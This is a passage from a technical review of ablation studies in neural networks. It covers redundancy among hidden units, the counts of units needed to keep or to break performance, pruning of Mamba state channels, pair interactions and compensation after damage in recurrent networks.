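The last explanation is easy to miss because it arises from the averaging. Suppose a test text contains 40 kinds of sentence in equal numbers, and the network needs a different unit for each kind, so that removing the unit worsens prediction on that kind by 1 bit per character. Averaged over the text, every unit has a drop of 0.025 bit per character, and the pattern looks flat even though a single unit accounts for the whole drop on any one sentence.

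The channel edits support the first explanation for the Sokoban network. Changing a box channel usually sends the box in that channel's direction, and most levels need pushes in several directions. The agent-movement channels also show the effect of averaging. Edits to them succeeded 53.2% of the time because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues didn't test those moves separately.

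The Sokoban network has between three and six box channels for each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues call them redundant but give two reasons why having several is useful. First, a single operation can carry information only one square, so channels in several layers let a route grow by several squares before the next move. Second, short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels cover those from about 10 to 50 moves ahead, so the network can plan to push one box right through a square now and another box down through it later. Channels with different time ranges therefore can't fully replace each other. To find out whether channels with the same range can, a researcher would have to remove the memory of one "right" channel, then of all of them, and compare the damage.

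It is plausible but unproven that layers in Mamba hold copies of the same signal. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) ablated a set of channels that respond to the marker at the start of a text. In a model with 130 million parameters, this raised the loss by 3.76 nats (about 5.4 bits) more than ablating a random set of the same size. Ablating the set in the first layer alone produced 46% of the effect of ablating it in all layers in that model, but only 13% in one with 2.8 billion parameters. The paper describes this as consistent with growing redundancy, but it is equally consistent with later layers taking over different parts of the computation. Ablating each layer separately would help distinguish these explanations, because if the layers hold copies, the single-layer effects should add up to much less than the joint effect.

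For the 16-unit AlgZoo network, Keane's ablations make it unlikely that the units are mostly copies, since removing a unit that has an intact copy would do little harm. Averaging is plausible because the network encodes the answer in two ways, and splitting the sequences by which of the two largest numbers comes first would test this. The signal is also likely to be spread over many units, because Keane found that only two or three combinations of the units' values account for most of the variation in the output.

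### How training shapes the pattern

Two networks can perform the same computation with very different numbers of units. *Grokking Can Be Steered* shows this on addition modulo 31, where sums wrap around to 0 after 30. The main network is fully connected and feedforward, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, so the results carry over to recurrent networks only by analogy.

The study measures concentration from the weights that leave each neuron. If $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

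$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The number of effective neurons equals 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Standard training gave about 154 effective neurons, with 84 of the 256 nearly unused. When the researchers rescaled the gradients during training so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the number rose to 254. Both networks used the same method of addition, and their test accuracy was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6%.

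The difference comes from a contest between learning and weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls all weights towards zero. At each step, the optimiser receives

$$g_j + \lambda w_j$$

for neuron $j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient, $w_j$ the neuron's weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Adam, the optimiser in this case, largely ignores the overall size of this sum, so the outcome depends on how its two parts compare. If the gradient is large relative to the decay term, the neuron keeps learning. If it is small, decay wins and the neuron falls out of use.

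Two further experiments support this account. Rescaling only each neuron's decay term spread the computation over 99% of the layer. Equalising the gradients while keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay fixed left the figure at 57%. The ratio therefore matters more than the gradient alone.

The pattern can also change during training. Under standard training, the network first used nearly all of its neurons to memorise its training examples, and the computation became concentrated in fewer neurons only as the network learned to generalise. Switching to equalised gradients then raised the effective share of neurons from 60% to above 95% within 300 passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

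Which network tolerated deletion better depended on the order:

| Order of deletion | Measure | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average accuracy as up to 80% of neurons go | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights first | Average accuracy as up to 80% of neurons go | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most damaging first | Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Share removed with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |

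The concentrated network did better than the distributed one only in the last test, in which its nearly unused neurons were removed first. Its higher starting accuracy explains only a small part of that advantage. In networks with 2,048 neurons in the layer, where both versions started at 99.8%, the concentrated one needed an average of 143 neurons to stay at 95%, compared with 1,692 for the distributed one.

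If a network depends on 150 units, that number reflects its training as well as its task. Researchers can learn little about the tasks of two recurrent networks by comparing their contribution patterns if the networks were trained with different optimisers or amounts of weight decay.

The study didn't test recurrent networks, and weight decay doesn't always leave units unused. ARC trained the AlgZoo networks with a small amount of weight decay, yet the 16-unit network seems to use every unit. It probably needs them all, since the version ARC built by hand, which reaches 99% accuracy, has 22.

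## How many units recover full performance

"The network needs only ten units" can mean that removing those ten destroys the performance, or that keeping only those ten preserves it. Testing these two claims takes separate measurements, which can give very different counts for the same network.

Suppose 100 hidden units are exact copies of one another. Any one of them is enough to recover full performance, but a researcher would have to remove all 100 to destroy the performance. If the units were instead useful only together, removing any one would destroy the performance, and all of them would be needed to recover it.

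To define the two counts, fix a share $\theta$ of the predictive gap that counts as success, such as 0.95:

$$k_{\text{keep}} = \min\{|S| : v(S) \ge \theta\, v(N)\}$$
$$k_{\text{remove}} = \min\{|T| : v(N \setminus T) < \theta\, v(N)\}$$

A set $S$ that meets the first condition is sufficient, and a set $T$ that meets the second is necessary. "Necessary" describes the set as a whole, since each unit in it may be dispensable on its own. The full network is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, so only small sets are informative.

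The four-unit network, where A and B are copies and C and D work only together, has these counts:

| Share of the gap required | Fewest units to keep | Fewest units to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 (A or B) | 2 (A and B) |
| 100% | 3 (C, D and either A or B) | 1 (C or D) |

Raising the requirement from half the gap to all of it makes the network harder to reproduce and easier to break.

Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, call a set vital if it shares at least one unit with every sufficient set. Removing a vital set always breaks the network, because no sufficient set is left intact. The converse holds only if adding units to a sufficient set never harms performance. Otherwise, removing a set can break the network even though a sufficient set survives, because other surviving units interfere with it.

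The Italian agreement networks fell to chance after losing fewer than four units, but nobody has reported how many units are enough to recover their full performance.

### The recovery curve

A recovery curve plots the recovered share against the number of units kept. Researchers usually rank the units by some measure of importance, keep the top one, then the top two, and so on. If $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ is the ranking, the curve is

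$$R(k) = \frac{v(\{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k\})}{v(N)}$$

The four-unit network gives a different curve for each ranking. Its predictive gap is 1.0 bit, so the entries are both bits recovered and shares:

| Units kept | Ranked by leave-one-out drop (C, D, A, B) | Ranked by add-one-in gain (A, B, C, D) | Best set of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
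| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Three units are enough to recover full performance. Taking units in order of leave-one-out drop requires three, while taking them in order of add-one-in gain requires all four, because that order puts both copies ahead of C and D. If recovering half the gap were enough, the add-one-in order would do better, requiring one unit instead of three.

The number of units needed to recover full performance can also depend on the metric. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a keep-only test on a 64-neuron probe, a small classifier attached to a language model. These neurons are part of the probe, not hidden units of the language model. With only the top 10 neurons, the system answered 117 of 198 questions correctly, the same as with all 64. But the probe detected 250 of 289 "safe" cases with 10 neurons and 257 with 20 or more, so full performance on this metric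 required 20.

The count also depends on which units the researchers choose to make removable. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied simulated nervous systems built from connectomes, maps of an animal's neural wiring. They tested a published walking circuit of 148 neurons. It worked in all 32 held-out versions of the simulation but failed whenever they removed one or more of its three interneurons. The other neurons in the circuit are input and output neurons, which the search always keeps, so the same result could be reported as 148 neurons or as three.

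The best set also depended on the tolerance and the task. Mahdavi and colleagues found only one set of 148 neurons when the walking score could fall by at most 0.05 on average, but they found others of 148 or 149 when it could fall by 0.10. When only the task changed, the best sets had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the neurons that the search always keeps, these two sets contained 11 different neurons between them, three of which were in both.

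### The effective number of units

Some researchers summarise a contribution pattern with a single number instead of a curve. The effective number that *Grokking Can Be Steered* computed from outgoing weights works for contributions too. If unit $i$ has contribution $c_i$, its share is $p_i = c_i / \sum_j c_j$, and the effective number of units is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

In the four-unit network, the leave-one-out drops give C and D shares of one half each, so the effective number of units is $1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2$. The add-one-in gains give A and B shares of one half each, so the effective number is again 2, but the two pairs have no unit in common. Neither pair recovers full performance, since C and D together recover 40% of the gap and A and B together recover 60%.

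An effective number therefore describes how evenly a measure distributes credit among units, and can't be used to decide how many units to keep. It also stops being meaningful when some units reduce performance. For example, contributions of 1, 1 and −1 bit give shares of 1, 1 and −1, and an effective number of one third of a unit.

### Searching for the smallest set

A network with 1,300 hidden units has about 118 billion sets of four, so researchers can't test every set. Sharma and Srivastava proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is PSPACE-hard for recurrent circuits of simple on/off units, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Finding a sufficient set within a factor of $c \log n$ of the smallest size is also PSPACE-hard, for any constant $c$.

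The problem is hard because activity in a recurrent network can circulate for a very long time before it reaches the output unit. Even deciding whether the output will ever switch on is PSPACE-hard, whereas in a feedforward circuit a single pass is enough to tell. Ablation studies avoid this part of the problem by using test sequences of fixed length, but the number of sets of units to consider is still enormous.

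The method that takes the least computation is to score each unit once, then add or remove units in order of score. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used this method on feedforward image classifiers because redundancy made the effects of most single ablations negligible. When they ranked all the neurons together, removing those with the least information about the image's class did more harm than removing random ones. But the same measure was useful for ranking neurons within a single layer in networks with ReLU units. It would therefore make sense to rank each layer of a two-layer LSTM separately.

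Greedy search recalculates the scores after every change. Forward search starts with every unit ablated and, at each step, restores the one that improves performance most. Suppose it restores A first in the four-unit network. Restoring any other single unit then gives no further improvement. The search finishes with three units if it happens to pick C or D next, and with four if it picks B.

Backward search starts from the intact network and repeatedly removes the unit whose removal reduces performance least. Here it can remove A or B without reducing performance. Every further removal would reduce performance by at least 0.4 bit, so the search stops at the correct answer of three units. In other networks it can keep too many units. If unit X does the same work as Y and Z together, removing any one of them at first has no effect, so the search may remove X and keep both Y and Z when X alone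 would have been enough. For 1,300 units, a complete backward search takes about 845,000 runs.

Beam search keeps several candidate sets at each step. In the four-unit network, a forward search that keeps the pairs A and B, A and C, and A and D will find the three-unit answer at the next step.

Group testing is faster when only a few units matter. The researcher removes a large block of units, splits the block if the network fails, and tests each part. One run can eliminate hundreds of irrelevant units. For the walking circuit, Mahdavi and colleagues reached 148 neurons this way in five of seven attempts, using 66 to 97 evaluations. Their beam search stopped at 221 neurons on that circuit, but it did better than group testing on a simulation of an entire central nervous system.

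### Learning a mask

Researchers can also let gradient descent choose the units. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this with the English LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found units 776 and 988. At a chosen step, they replaced the hidden state $h$ with

$$\hat h = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 for the units to change and 0 for the rest, and $b$ holds their new values. Training sets both $m$ and $b$. The goal is to make the network switch to the other form of the verb, so training minimises the ratio

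$$\frac{p(\text{the form the network preferred})}{p(\text{the other form})}$$

while a penalty limits the number of units in the mask. An intervention succeeds if the ratio drops below 1.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient because its values can't change by small amounts. De Cao and colleagues therefore trained with random mask values between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution that often gives exactly 0. Gradient descent adjusted each unit's distribution, and after training they rounded the mask to zeros and ones. A further penalty discouraged changes to the network's other predictions.

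The experiments tested verb number and pronoun gender. In pronoun sentences such as "The ranger yelled because", the mask had to switch the next word from "he" to "she" or the reverse.

| Task | Steps changed | Average number of units | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | Subject only | 5.7 | 91.5% |
| Verb number | Every step | 2.0 | 95.8% |
| Pronoun gender | Subject only | 5.3 | 93.9% |
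| Pronoun gender | Every step | 3.0 | 99.9% |

The units selected depended on when the masks acted. For verb number, the every-step masks always included units 776 and 79, and never 988. The masks that acted only at the subject always included units 79, 93, 498 and 630, but included 776 in just 20% of runs. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units in the subject-only masks help to start storing the number, while other units or the cell state hold it afterwards. In five networks trained from different starting weights, subject-only masks needed 4.7 units on average and switched 88.7% of predictions.

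Learning a mask took half an hour. REINFORCE, an older method that learns from random trials without a gradient through the mask, took 3.6 hours to find masks that averaged 6.0 units and switched 87.6% of predictions. De Cao and colleagues also ranked the units with Integrated Gradients, which estimates each unit's influence from gradients, but zeroing the top 26 switched only 31.5% of predictions. The comparison with Integrated Gradients is uneven because the learned masks could insert whatever values worked best, while that method could only insert zeros.

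These counts also match neither of the two defined above, because training picks the inserted values $b$ to push the network towards the wrong answer, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A successful mask shows that a few units can control the verb, but not that the network would fail if it merely lost their information, or that those units could produce the right verb without the others. It therefore remains unknown how many other units 776 and 988 depend on.

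One could answer that question using the same technique with a different objective. The mask would select the units to keep, all the others would take uninformative values, and training would minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty on the number of units kept.

### Keep-only tests and retraining

An earlier study did run keep-only tests, but on classifiers that read the hidden states of recurrent networks. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained an LSTM translation network and an LSTM language model. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden state, and ranked the units by the classifier's weights. In one test they zeroed every unit outside the top or bottom of the ranking. In another they retrained the classifier on the chosen units alone. For English, the accuracies in per cent were:

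| Network | Units kept | Same classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | All | 93.5 | – |
| Translation | Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Translation | Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Translation | Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |
| Language model | All | 92.9 | – |
| Language model | Top 10% | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Language model | Top 20% | 72.4 | 89.4 |
| Language model | Bottom 20% | 24.7 | 79.2 |

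With the top 20% of the translation network's units, the original classifier falls just short of 85% accuracy, while a retrained one exceeds 85% with only the top 10%. Even the bottom 20% are enough to reach 85% after retraining. The information is spread widely through the hidden state, and the original classifier made little use of most of it.

Dalvi and colleagues conclude that 20% of the units regain much of the performance. This is true compared with the zeroed classifier, but not always compared with another baseline they report, which gives each word its most frequent tag. On English, that baseline scores 91.6%. The full translation classifier scores only 1.9 percentage points higher, and the retrained top 20% of units recover none of that gap. On German, the baseline scores 89.3%, all units score 93.6% and the retrained top 20% score 92.8%, so the top 20% recover 81% of the gap.

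None of these tests changed the recurrent networks. Dalvi and colleagues did ablate the networks in other tests, but never tried keeping only a small set of units. They ranked each unit by how closely its activity matched that of some unit in a separately trained network. Removing the top 50 units of a translation network, 2.5% of the total, lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points.

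*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the retraining test to larger models. To match the accuracy of the full set, a classifier generally needed fewer units from the recurrent model ELMo than from the others, and it needed more from a transformer version of ELMo. These counts don't show how many units the models need for their own predictions.

### Pruning the state of Mamba

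More recent counts come from engineers trying to make Mamba-2, a recurrent state-space language model, faster and smaller. They remove channels of its hidden state and measure how well the model still works, which amounts to a keep-only test on the model itself.

In *PerfMamba*, Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues (2025) pruned a version with 130 million parameters. They ranked channels by the average value of a gate that controls how strongly new input overwrites old content. Removing up to 30% of the channels lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7% across four multiple-choice tests. Removing between 30% and 70% lowered it by an average of 12.2%, and removing more than 70% lowered it by an average of 22.3%.

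These averages hide large differences between the tests. Measured from the score for guessing, the recovered shares with 90% of the channels removed are:

| Test | Guessing | Intact | 90% removed | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 65% | 60% | 67% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 37% | 28% | 25% |
| ARC Easy | About 25% | 57% | 25% | About 0% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 22% | 20–22% | No gap to recover |

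With a tenth of its channels, the model thus keeps two thirds of its advantage over guessing on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, but none of it on ARC Easy, a test of school science. The intact model scored below guessing on OpenBookQA, so it had no advantage to lose when pruned, though Asif and colleagues describe its performance there as remarkably stable. Including that test makes the average loss from pruning look smaller.

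In *GHOST*, Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026) pruned channels from a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. They scored each channel by multiplying the square of its value by the square of its weight in the output, then averaging over sample text. A channel scores low if either factor is close to zero. They measured performance by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, so lower is better. The intact model's perplexity was 13.17.

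| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 13.24 | 13.51 | 14.23 | 16.16 | 25.07 |
| Random | 13.52 | 15.04 | 17.77 | 30.14 | 64.21 |
| Estimated from gradients | 13.18 | 13.26 | 13.94 | 4,255 | 4,690 |
| Size of weights | 427.7 | 22.39 | 29.34 | 39.96 | 69.49 |

With the GHOST ranking, removing half the channels raises the loss by 0.11 bits per token, removing 70% raises it by 0.30 bits, and removing 90% raises it by 0.93 bits. If a perplexity of up to 15 is acceptable, keeping half the channels by this ranking is enough, but keeping a random 70% is not quite enough.

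The gradient ranking performs slightly better than GHOST up to 50% and then collapses. Menezes and Kyrillidis attribute the collapse to its scores, which come from the intact model and go out of date as pruning changes the layers. GHOST prunes one layer at a time and recalculates the activity that reaches the next layer.

Keeping fewer units can give better performance. When channels were ranked by weight size, removing 10% of them raised the perplexity to 427.7, but removing 30% raised it only to 22.39. So even if some number of units is enough to recover full performance, a larger set from the same ranking may not be.

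Smaller models had less redundancy. When GHOST removed half the channels, perplexity rose by 12% in the model with 130 million parameters and by 6% in the model with 2.7 billion.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, half the channels still contain more than 12 million hidden units. The model has 6,144 channels, each consisting of 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, for a total of about 25 million hidden units. The results show that much of the state is dispensable, but not that a small set of hidden units is enough. They also can't be used to calculate the share of performance recovered, because Menezes and Kyrillidis don't report the perplexity with every channel removed.

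### A transformer comparison

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured both counts on the same predictions in a transformer, Llama-3.1-8B. They found six neurons that help the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six usually changed the prediction greatly, although removing any one did almost nothing. Keeping the six, plus four neurons that are active on most text, largely preserved the prediction even when they removed the other neurons of the same type in the six layers studied. The rest of the model stayed intact, so the six are sufficient only within those layers.

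Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, went further and zeroed every neuron of this type in the whole model except a small chosen set. Their model was a small transformer trained on children's stories and built so that only eight such neurons per layer are active at a time. For each of 16 prompts, a beam search added neurons to the set until it alone gave the right word at least 95% of its original probability. The median set size was 12 neurons, and one prompt didn't reach 95% with 50.

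They also removed each set from the intact model and measured how much of the word's probability was left:

| Predicted word | Neurons kept to reach 95% | Probability left after removing them | Neurons removed to cut it to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | 10 | 4% | 9 |
| table | 19 | 1% | 4 |
| read | 10 | 60% | More than 50 |
| mirror | 3 | 91% | More than 50 |

For "table", 19 neurons are needed to reproduce the prediction, but removing only 4 breaks it. For "mirror", 3 neurons are enough to reproduce the prediction, yet removing them barely affects it, probably because other neurons support the same word. The counts for reproducing and breaking a prediction come from the same growing set of neurons, so a search aimed only at breaking it might need fewer.

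## When units duplicate, depend on or replace one another

A leave-one-out drop measures what a unit adds while all the others are working. To find out whether two units affect each other's importance, researchers also have to ablate both at once. The pair interaction combines the four measurements:

$$I_{ij} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\})$$

The same equation can be written in terms of drops, where $\text{drop}_{ij}$ is the performance lost when both units are ablated:

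$$\text{drop}_i + \text{drop}_j = \text{drop}_{ij} + I_{ij}$$

A negative interaction means redundancy, because losing both units costs more than the two single drops suggest. A positive one means synergy. On the four-unit network, where A and B are copies and C and D work only together, the values in bits per character are:

| Pair | All intact | Without the first | Without the second | Without both | Interaction |
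|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| C, D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| A, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

This is why the single drops don't add up to the 1.0-bit gap. The −0.6 interaction cancels the entire joint contribution of A and B, and the +0.4 interaction adds the joint contribution of C and D a second time.

Testing pairs isn't always enough. If the network had a third copy of A, ablating any two copies would leave one, and every pair among the three would have an interaction of zero. Only ablating all three would reveal the 0.6 bit. To be sure of finding every such group, a researcher has to test every subset. Each unit can be intact or ablated, so $N$ units take $2^N$ runs. The 16-unit AlgZoo network would take 65,536 runs, which is feasible. For 1,300 units, the number of runs has 392 digits, while testing every pair takes 844,350 joint ablations.

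An interaction also depends on the measure of performance. Suppose the right verb form scores 3 points higher than the wrong one. Units $i$ and $j$ contribute 2 points each to this margin, and the rest of the network contributes −1. Ablating either unit alone reduces the margin to 1, and the network still picks the right form. Ablating both reduces it to −1, and the network picks the wrong one. The interaction in accuracy is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which looks like complete redundancy, but the interaction in the margin is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, because the two contributions add up.

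### Interactions in trained networks

In an early test of pairs, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*) ablated units in a small feedforward network that classified handwritten digits. Ablating some pairs together did more damage than the two single ablations combined. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both units were removed. They concluded that the units held redundant information. This is plausible, but because they measured accuracy, units whose contributions simply add could have produced the same pattern.

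Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, trained an LSTM with 128 cells to control a simulated four-legged robot and looked for cells that helped it recover from a sideways shove. They ablated random sets of cells by fixing them at their average values, then identified seven cells that had been ablated unusually often in failed trials. Ablating those seven together cut the recovery rate from 100% to 3%. Random sets did that much damage only when they included nearly all the cells.

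The seven cells can probably substitute for one another to some extent. A random half of the 128 cells includes at least one of the seven about 99% of the time, so if removing any one of them were enough to cause a fall, removing a random half would almost always have caused one. A random half includes all seven less than 1% of the time.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, directly measured interactions between pairs of connections, rather than pairs of units. They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. One neuron has a connection to itself, a simple form of recurrence. Cutting that connection did more damage than cutting any other, but silencing the whole neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did no harm.

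The neuron's output means "do nothing". One input tends to activate the neuron, and its negative self-connection inhibits it. Removing the self-connection makes the neuron overactive, and the agent freezes. If the input connection is also removed, nothing drives the neuron and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists use the term "Sprague effect" for cases like this, where a second lesion repairs the damage from the first.

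Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated the same four-term difference for every pair of connections, but averaged it over many combinations of the other connections. This pair had the largest positive interaction. It is synergistic by the formula, but the two connections don't cooperate, since the network needs one only to counteract the other. A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that two units compute something together.

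### How damage spreads through a recurrent network

Ablating a hidden unit in a recurrent network changes the later inputs of the other hidden units, even those that feed into it, and this disturbance may grow or die out. In the simplest case, a single unit follows $h_t = w h_{t-1} + x_t$, and a disturbance of size $\delta$ has size $w^k \delta$ after $k$ steps. After 20 steps, the disturbance is 12% of its original size if $w = 0.9$ and 6.7 times its original size if $w = 1.1$, although a tanh activation would limit this growth.

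Ablating a unit at every step adds a new disturbance each time. With $w = 0.9$, disturbances of $\delta$ at every step build up to $\delta/(1 - 0.9) = 10\delta$, even though each one would die out by itself.

In the network Rush and colleagues studied, activity goes round a loop with each stride the robot takes. A push along the loop left the activity permanently out of step with its original rhythm. When the same push came at a different moment and pointed across the loop, its effect soon faded. The robot kept walking both times, so a lasting change in the hidden state doesn't have to reduce performance.

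The remaining units can also restore a value that a brief ablation erased. If units A and B are copies that feed each other, and a researcher zeroes A for one step, B can restore A's value at the next. If B instead gets its value only from A, ablating A at every step removes the value from B too. Recordings of the intact network would look the same in both cases, but B is a backup for A only in the first.

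Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, removed units in two ways to separate a unit's direct contribution from its effect on other units. They trained 50 LSTM agents, each with 128 units, to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer. They trained other agents to remember a stimulus over a delay and then choose the one that had not appeared. To lesion units, they set the chosen units' hidden and cell states to zero at every step and let the other units respond. To silence units, they ran the network normally, zeroed the chosen units in a copy of its activity and passed the copy to the later layers, so all the other units kept their normal values.

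Lin and colleagues had to silence many more units than they had to lesion before performance dropped. Much of the damage from a lesion therefore came through its effect on the rest of the recurrent network. If the surviving units had compensated on balance, lesions would have done less damage than silencing. Results were similar whether the units were random or ones whose activity tracked time. Lesions did much less harm in a version of the memory task where the right answer was always the same, so disrupting the hidden state mattered mainly when the agent had something to remember.

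Training affects how far damage spreads. In *Mutual information minimization enhances noise robustness and induces fault containment*, Tomoda and Yamaguti (2026) trained GRUs with 100 hidden units to separate two chaotic signals from their sum. For some networks, they added a penalty on the information shared between the two halves of the hidden state. They then zeroed up to 20 units in one half and measured $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than predicting the signal's average.

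| Signal | Penalty | Extra loss of $R^2$ from zeroing 20 units in the half more closely linked to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | Yes | 0.878 |
| Lorenz | No | 0.043 |
| Rössler | Yes | 0.211 |
| Rössler | No | 0.014 |

With the penalty, damage to one half left the other half's signal almost intact, whereas without it, damage to either half harmed a signal about equally. These results cover only networks that had learned the task almost perfectly (21 of 107 with the penalty and 36 of 50 without it). Because each output receives input from all 100 units, the experiment also can't separate damage that spread through the recurrent weights from damage that reached the output directly. Lin and colleagues' silencing method could separate the two.

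### Standing copies and compensation

A negative interaction shows that one unit can cover for another but not how. The survivor may have been supplying the same information all along, or it may have changed its activity in response to the damage. The two procedures that Lin and colleagues used can distinguish these cases if a researcher applies them to the same unit:

$$\text{compensation}_i = \text{drop}_i^{\text{frozen}} - \text{drop}_i^{\text{free}}$$

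The frozen drop is the performance lost to ablation when all the other units keep their recorded values, and the free drop is the performance lost when they can respond. If both are near zero, the other units' recorded activity was already enough to maintain performance. If the frozen drop is larger, changes in the other units reduced the damage. If the free drop is larger, those changes increased it.

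Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, designed recurrent spiking networks in which surviving neurons change their firing rates when others die. In their simplest example, two neurons inhibit each other and each fire 150 times a second. The sum of their rates, 300, represents the signal. When one dies, the other is no longer inhibited and doubles its rate, so the sum stays at 300. If the survivor's rate were held at 150, half the signal would be lost.

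No weights change, so the compensation is almost immediate. A larger network, with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, still tracked its signal after losing 75% of each type. But a network of 32 neurons that tracked two signals coped with losing a quarter of its neurons and temporarily stopped tracking one signal when half were gone. Barrett and colleagues derived the connections of these networks from the goal of representing a signal efficiently, so their results show that a recurrent network can compensate in this way, but not that trained networks usually do.

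Changes in the remaining units can reduce the damage from an ablation without replacing the ablated unit's function. Suppose unit $i$ adds 1 to the right answer's score, while unit $j$ receives input from $i$ and subtracts 0.4. The total is 0.6. Ablating $i$ with $j$ frozen brings the total to −0.4, a drop of 1.0. If $j$ can respond, its contribution falls to zero, and the total drops by only 0.6. The drop is 0.4 smaller because $j$ no longer subtracts from the score, though this could be mistaken for $j$ compensating for the loss of $i$.

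In transformers, this may explain much of what looks like self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened that signal in stages until they had fully reversed it, and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed.

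Of the 81 components, 68 responded roughly linearly to signal strength, and 52 of those were counterweights like $j$. A backup that switches on after damage would instead do nothing until the signal fell below some level, then rise. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere in the models.

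Real compensation can also produce a straight line. In Barrett and colleagues' two-neuron network, if a researcher holds the first neuron at rate $r_1$, the second fires at about $300 - r_1$, and it really does compensate for the first. The line shows only that the mechanism, in this case inhibition, was active before the damage. A researcher therefore also needs to know whether the surviving unit pushed the intact network's output toward or away from the right answer.

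| Explanation | Loss with the others frozen | Loss with the others free | Survivor's response as the unit weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing copy | Small | Small | Little or none |
| Counterweight | Larger | Smaller | Gradual, from opposing the answer |
| Mutual inhibition | Larger | Smaller | Gradual, from supporting the answer |
| Dormant backup | Larger | Smaller | None at first, then a rise |
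| Spreading damage | Smaller | Larger | Varies |

The graded test for a hidden unit would multiply its activity by, say, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at every step. There is little direct evidence from trained recurrent networks. Lin and colleagues' experiments come closest, and their results suggest that damage spreads. But those results were averaged over random sets of units, so some individual units may still have compensated.

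The remaining units may also keep the information in a form that the output layer can no longer use. Retraining only the output layer can test this. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* disabled a module attached to a recurrent network and then retrained the output weights. Performance recovered only partly on a delayed matching task and very little on the parity task, so disabling the module had evidently damaged the hidden state itself.

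Retraining more of the network would instead test whether it can relearn the task. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one layer of a feedforward image classifier and retrained the deeper layers. A single pass through the training data restored accuracy to within one percentage point of its original level.

### The same ablation in twenty networks

Silencing the special neurons in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* left 16 of 20 trained spiking networks unaffected but cut accuracy from 0.989 to 0.620 in one of the others.

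In this case, the recurrent neurons can't compensate for silencing the 40 special neurons. The special neurons receive the input directly and send signals only to the output layer, so silencing them can't change the activity of the 2,000 recurrent neurons. In the 16 unaffected networks, the recurrent neurons must already have been providing enough information for the task.

According to the paper, this redundancy is partly built in, because both groups receive the same input. In a brain, other cells may not receive the same signals, so losing such neurons could do more harm. The same caution applies to other artificial networks, since finding 16 of 20 networks unaffected doesn't show what would happen if a group had its own inputs.

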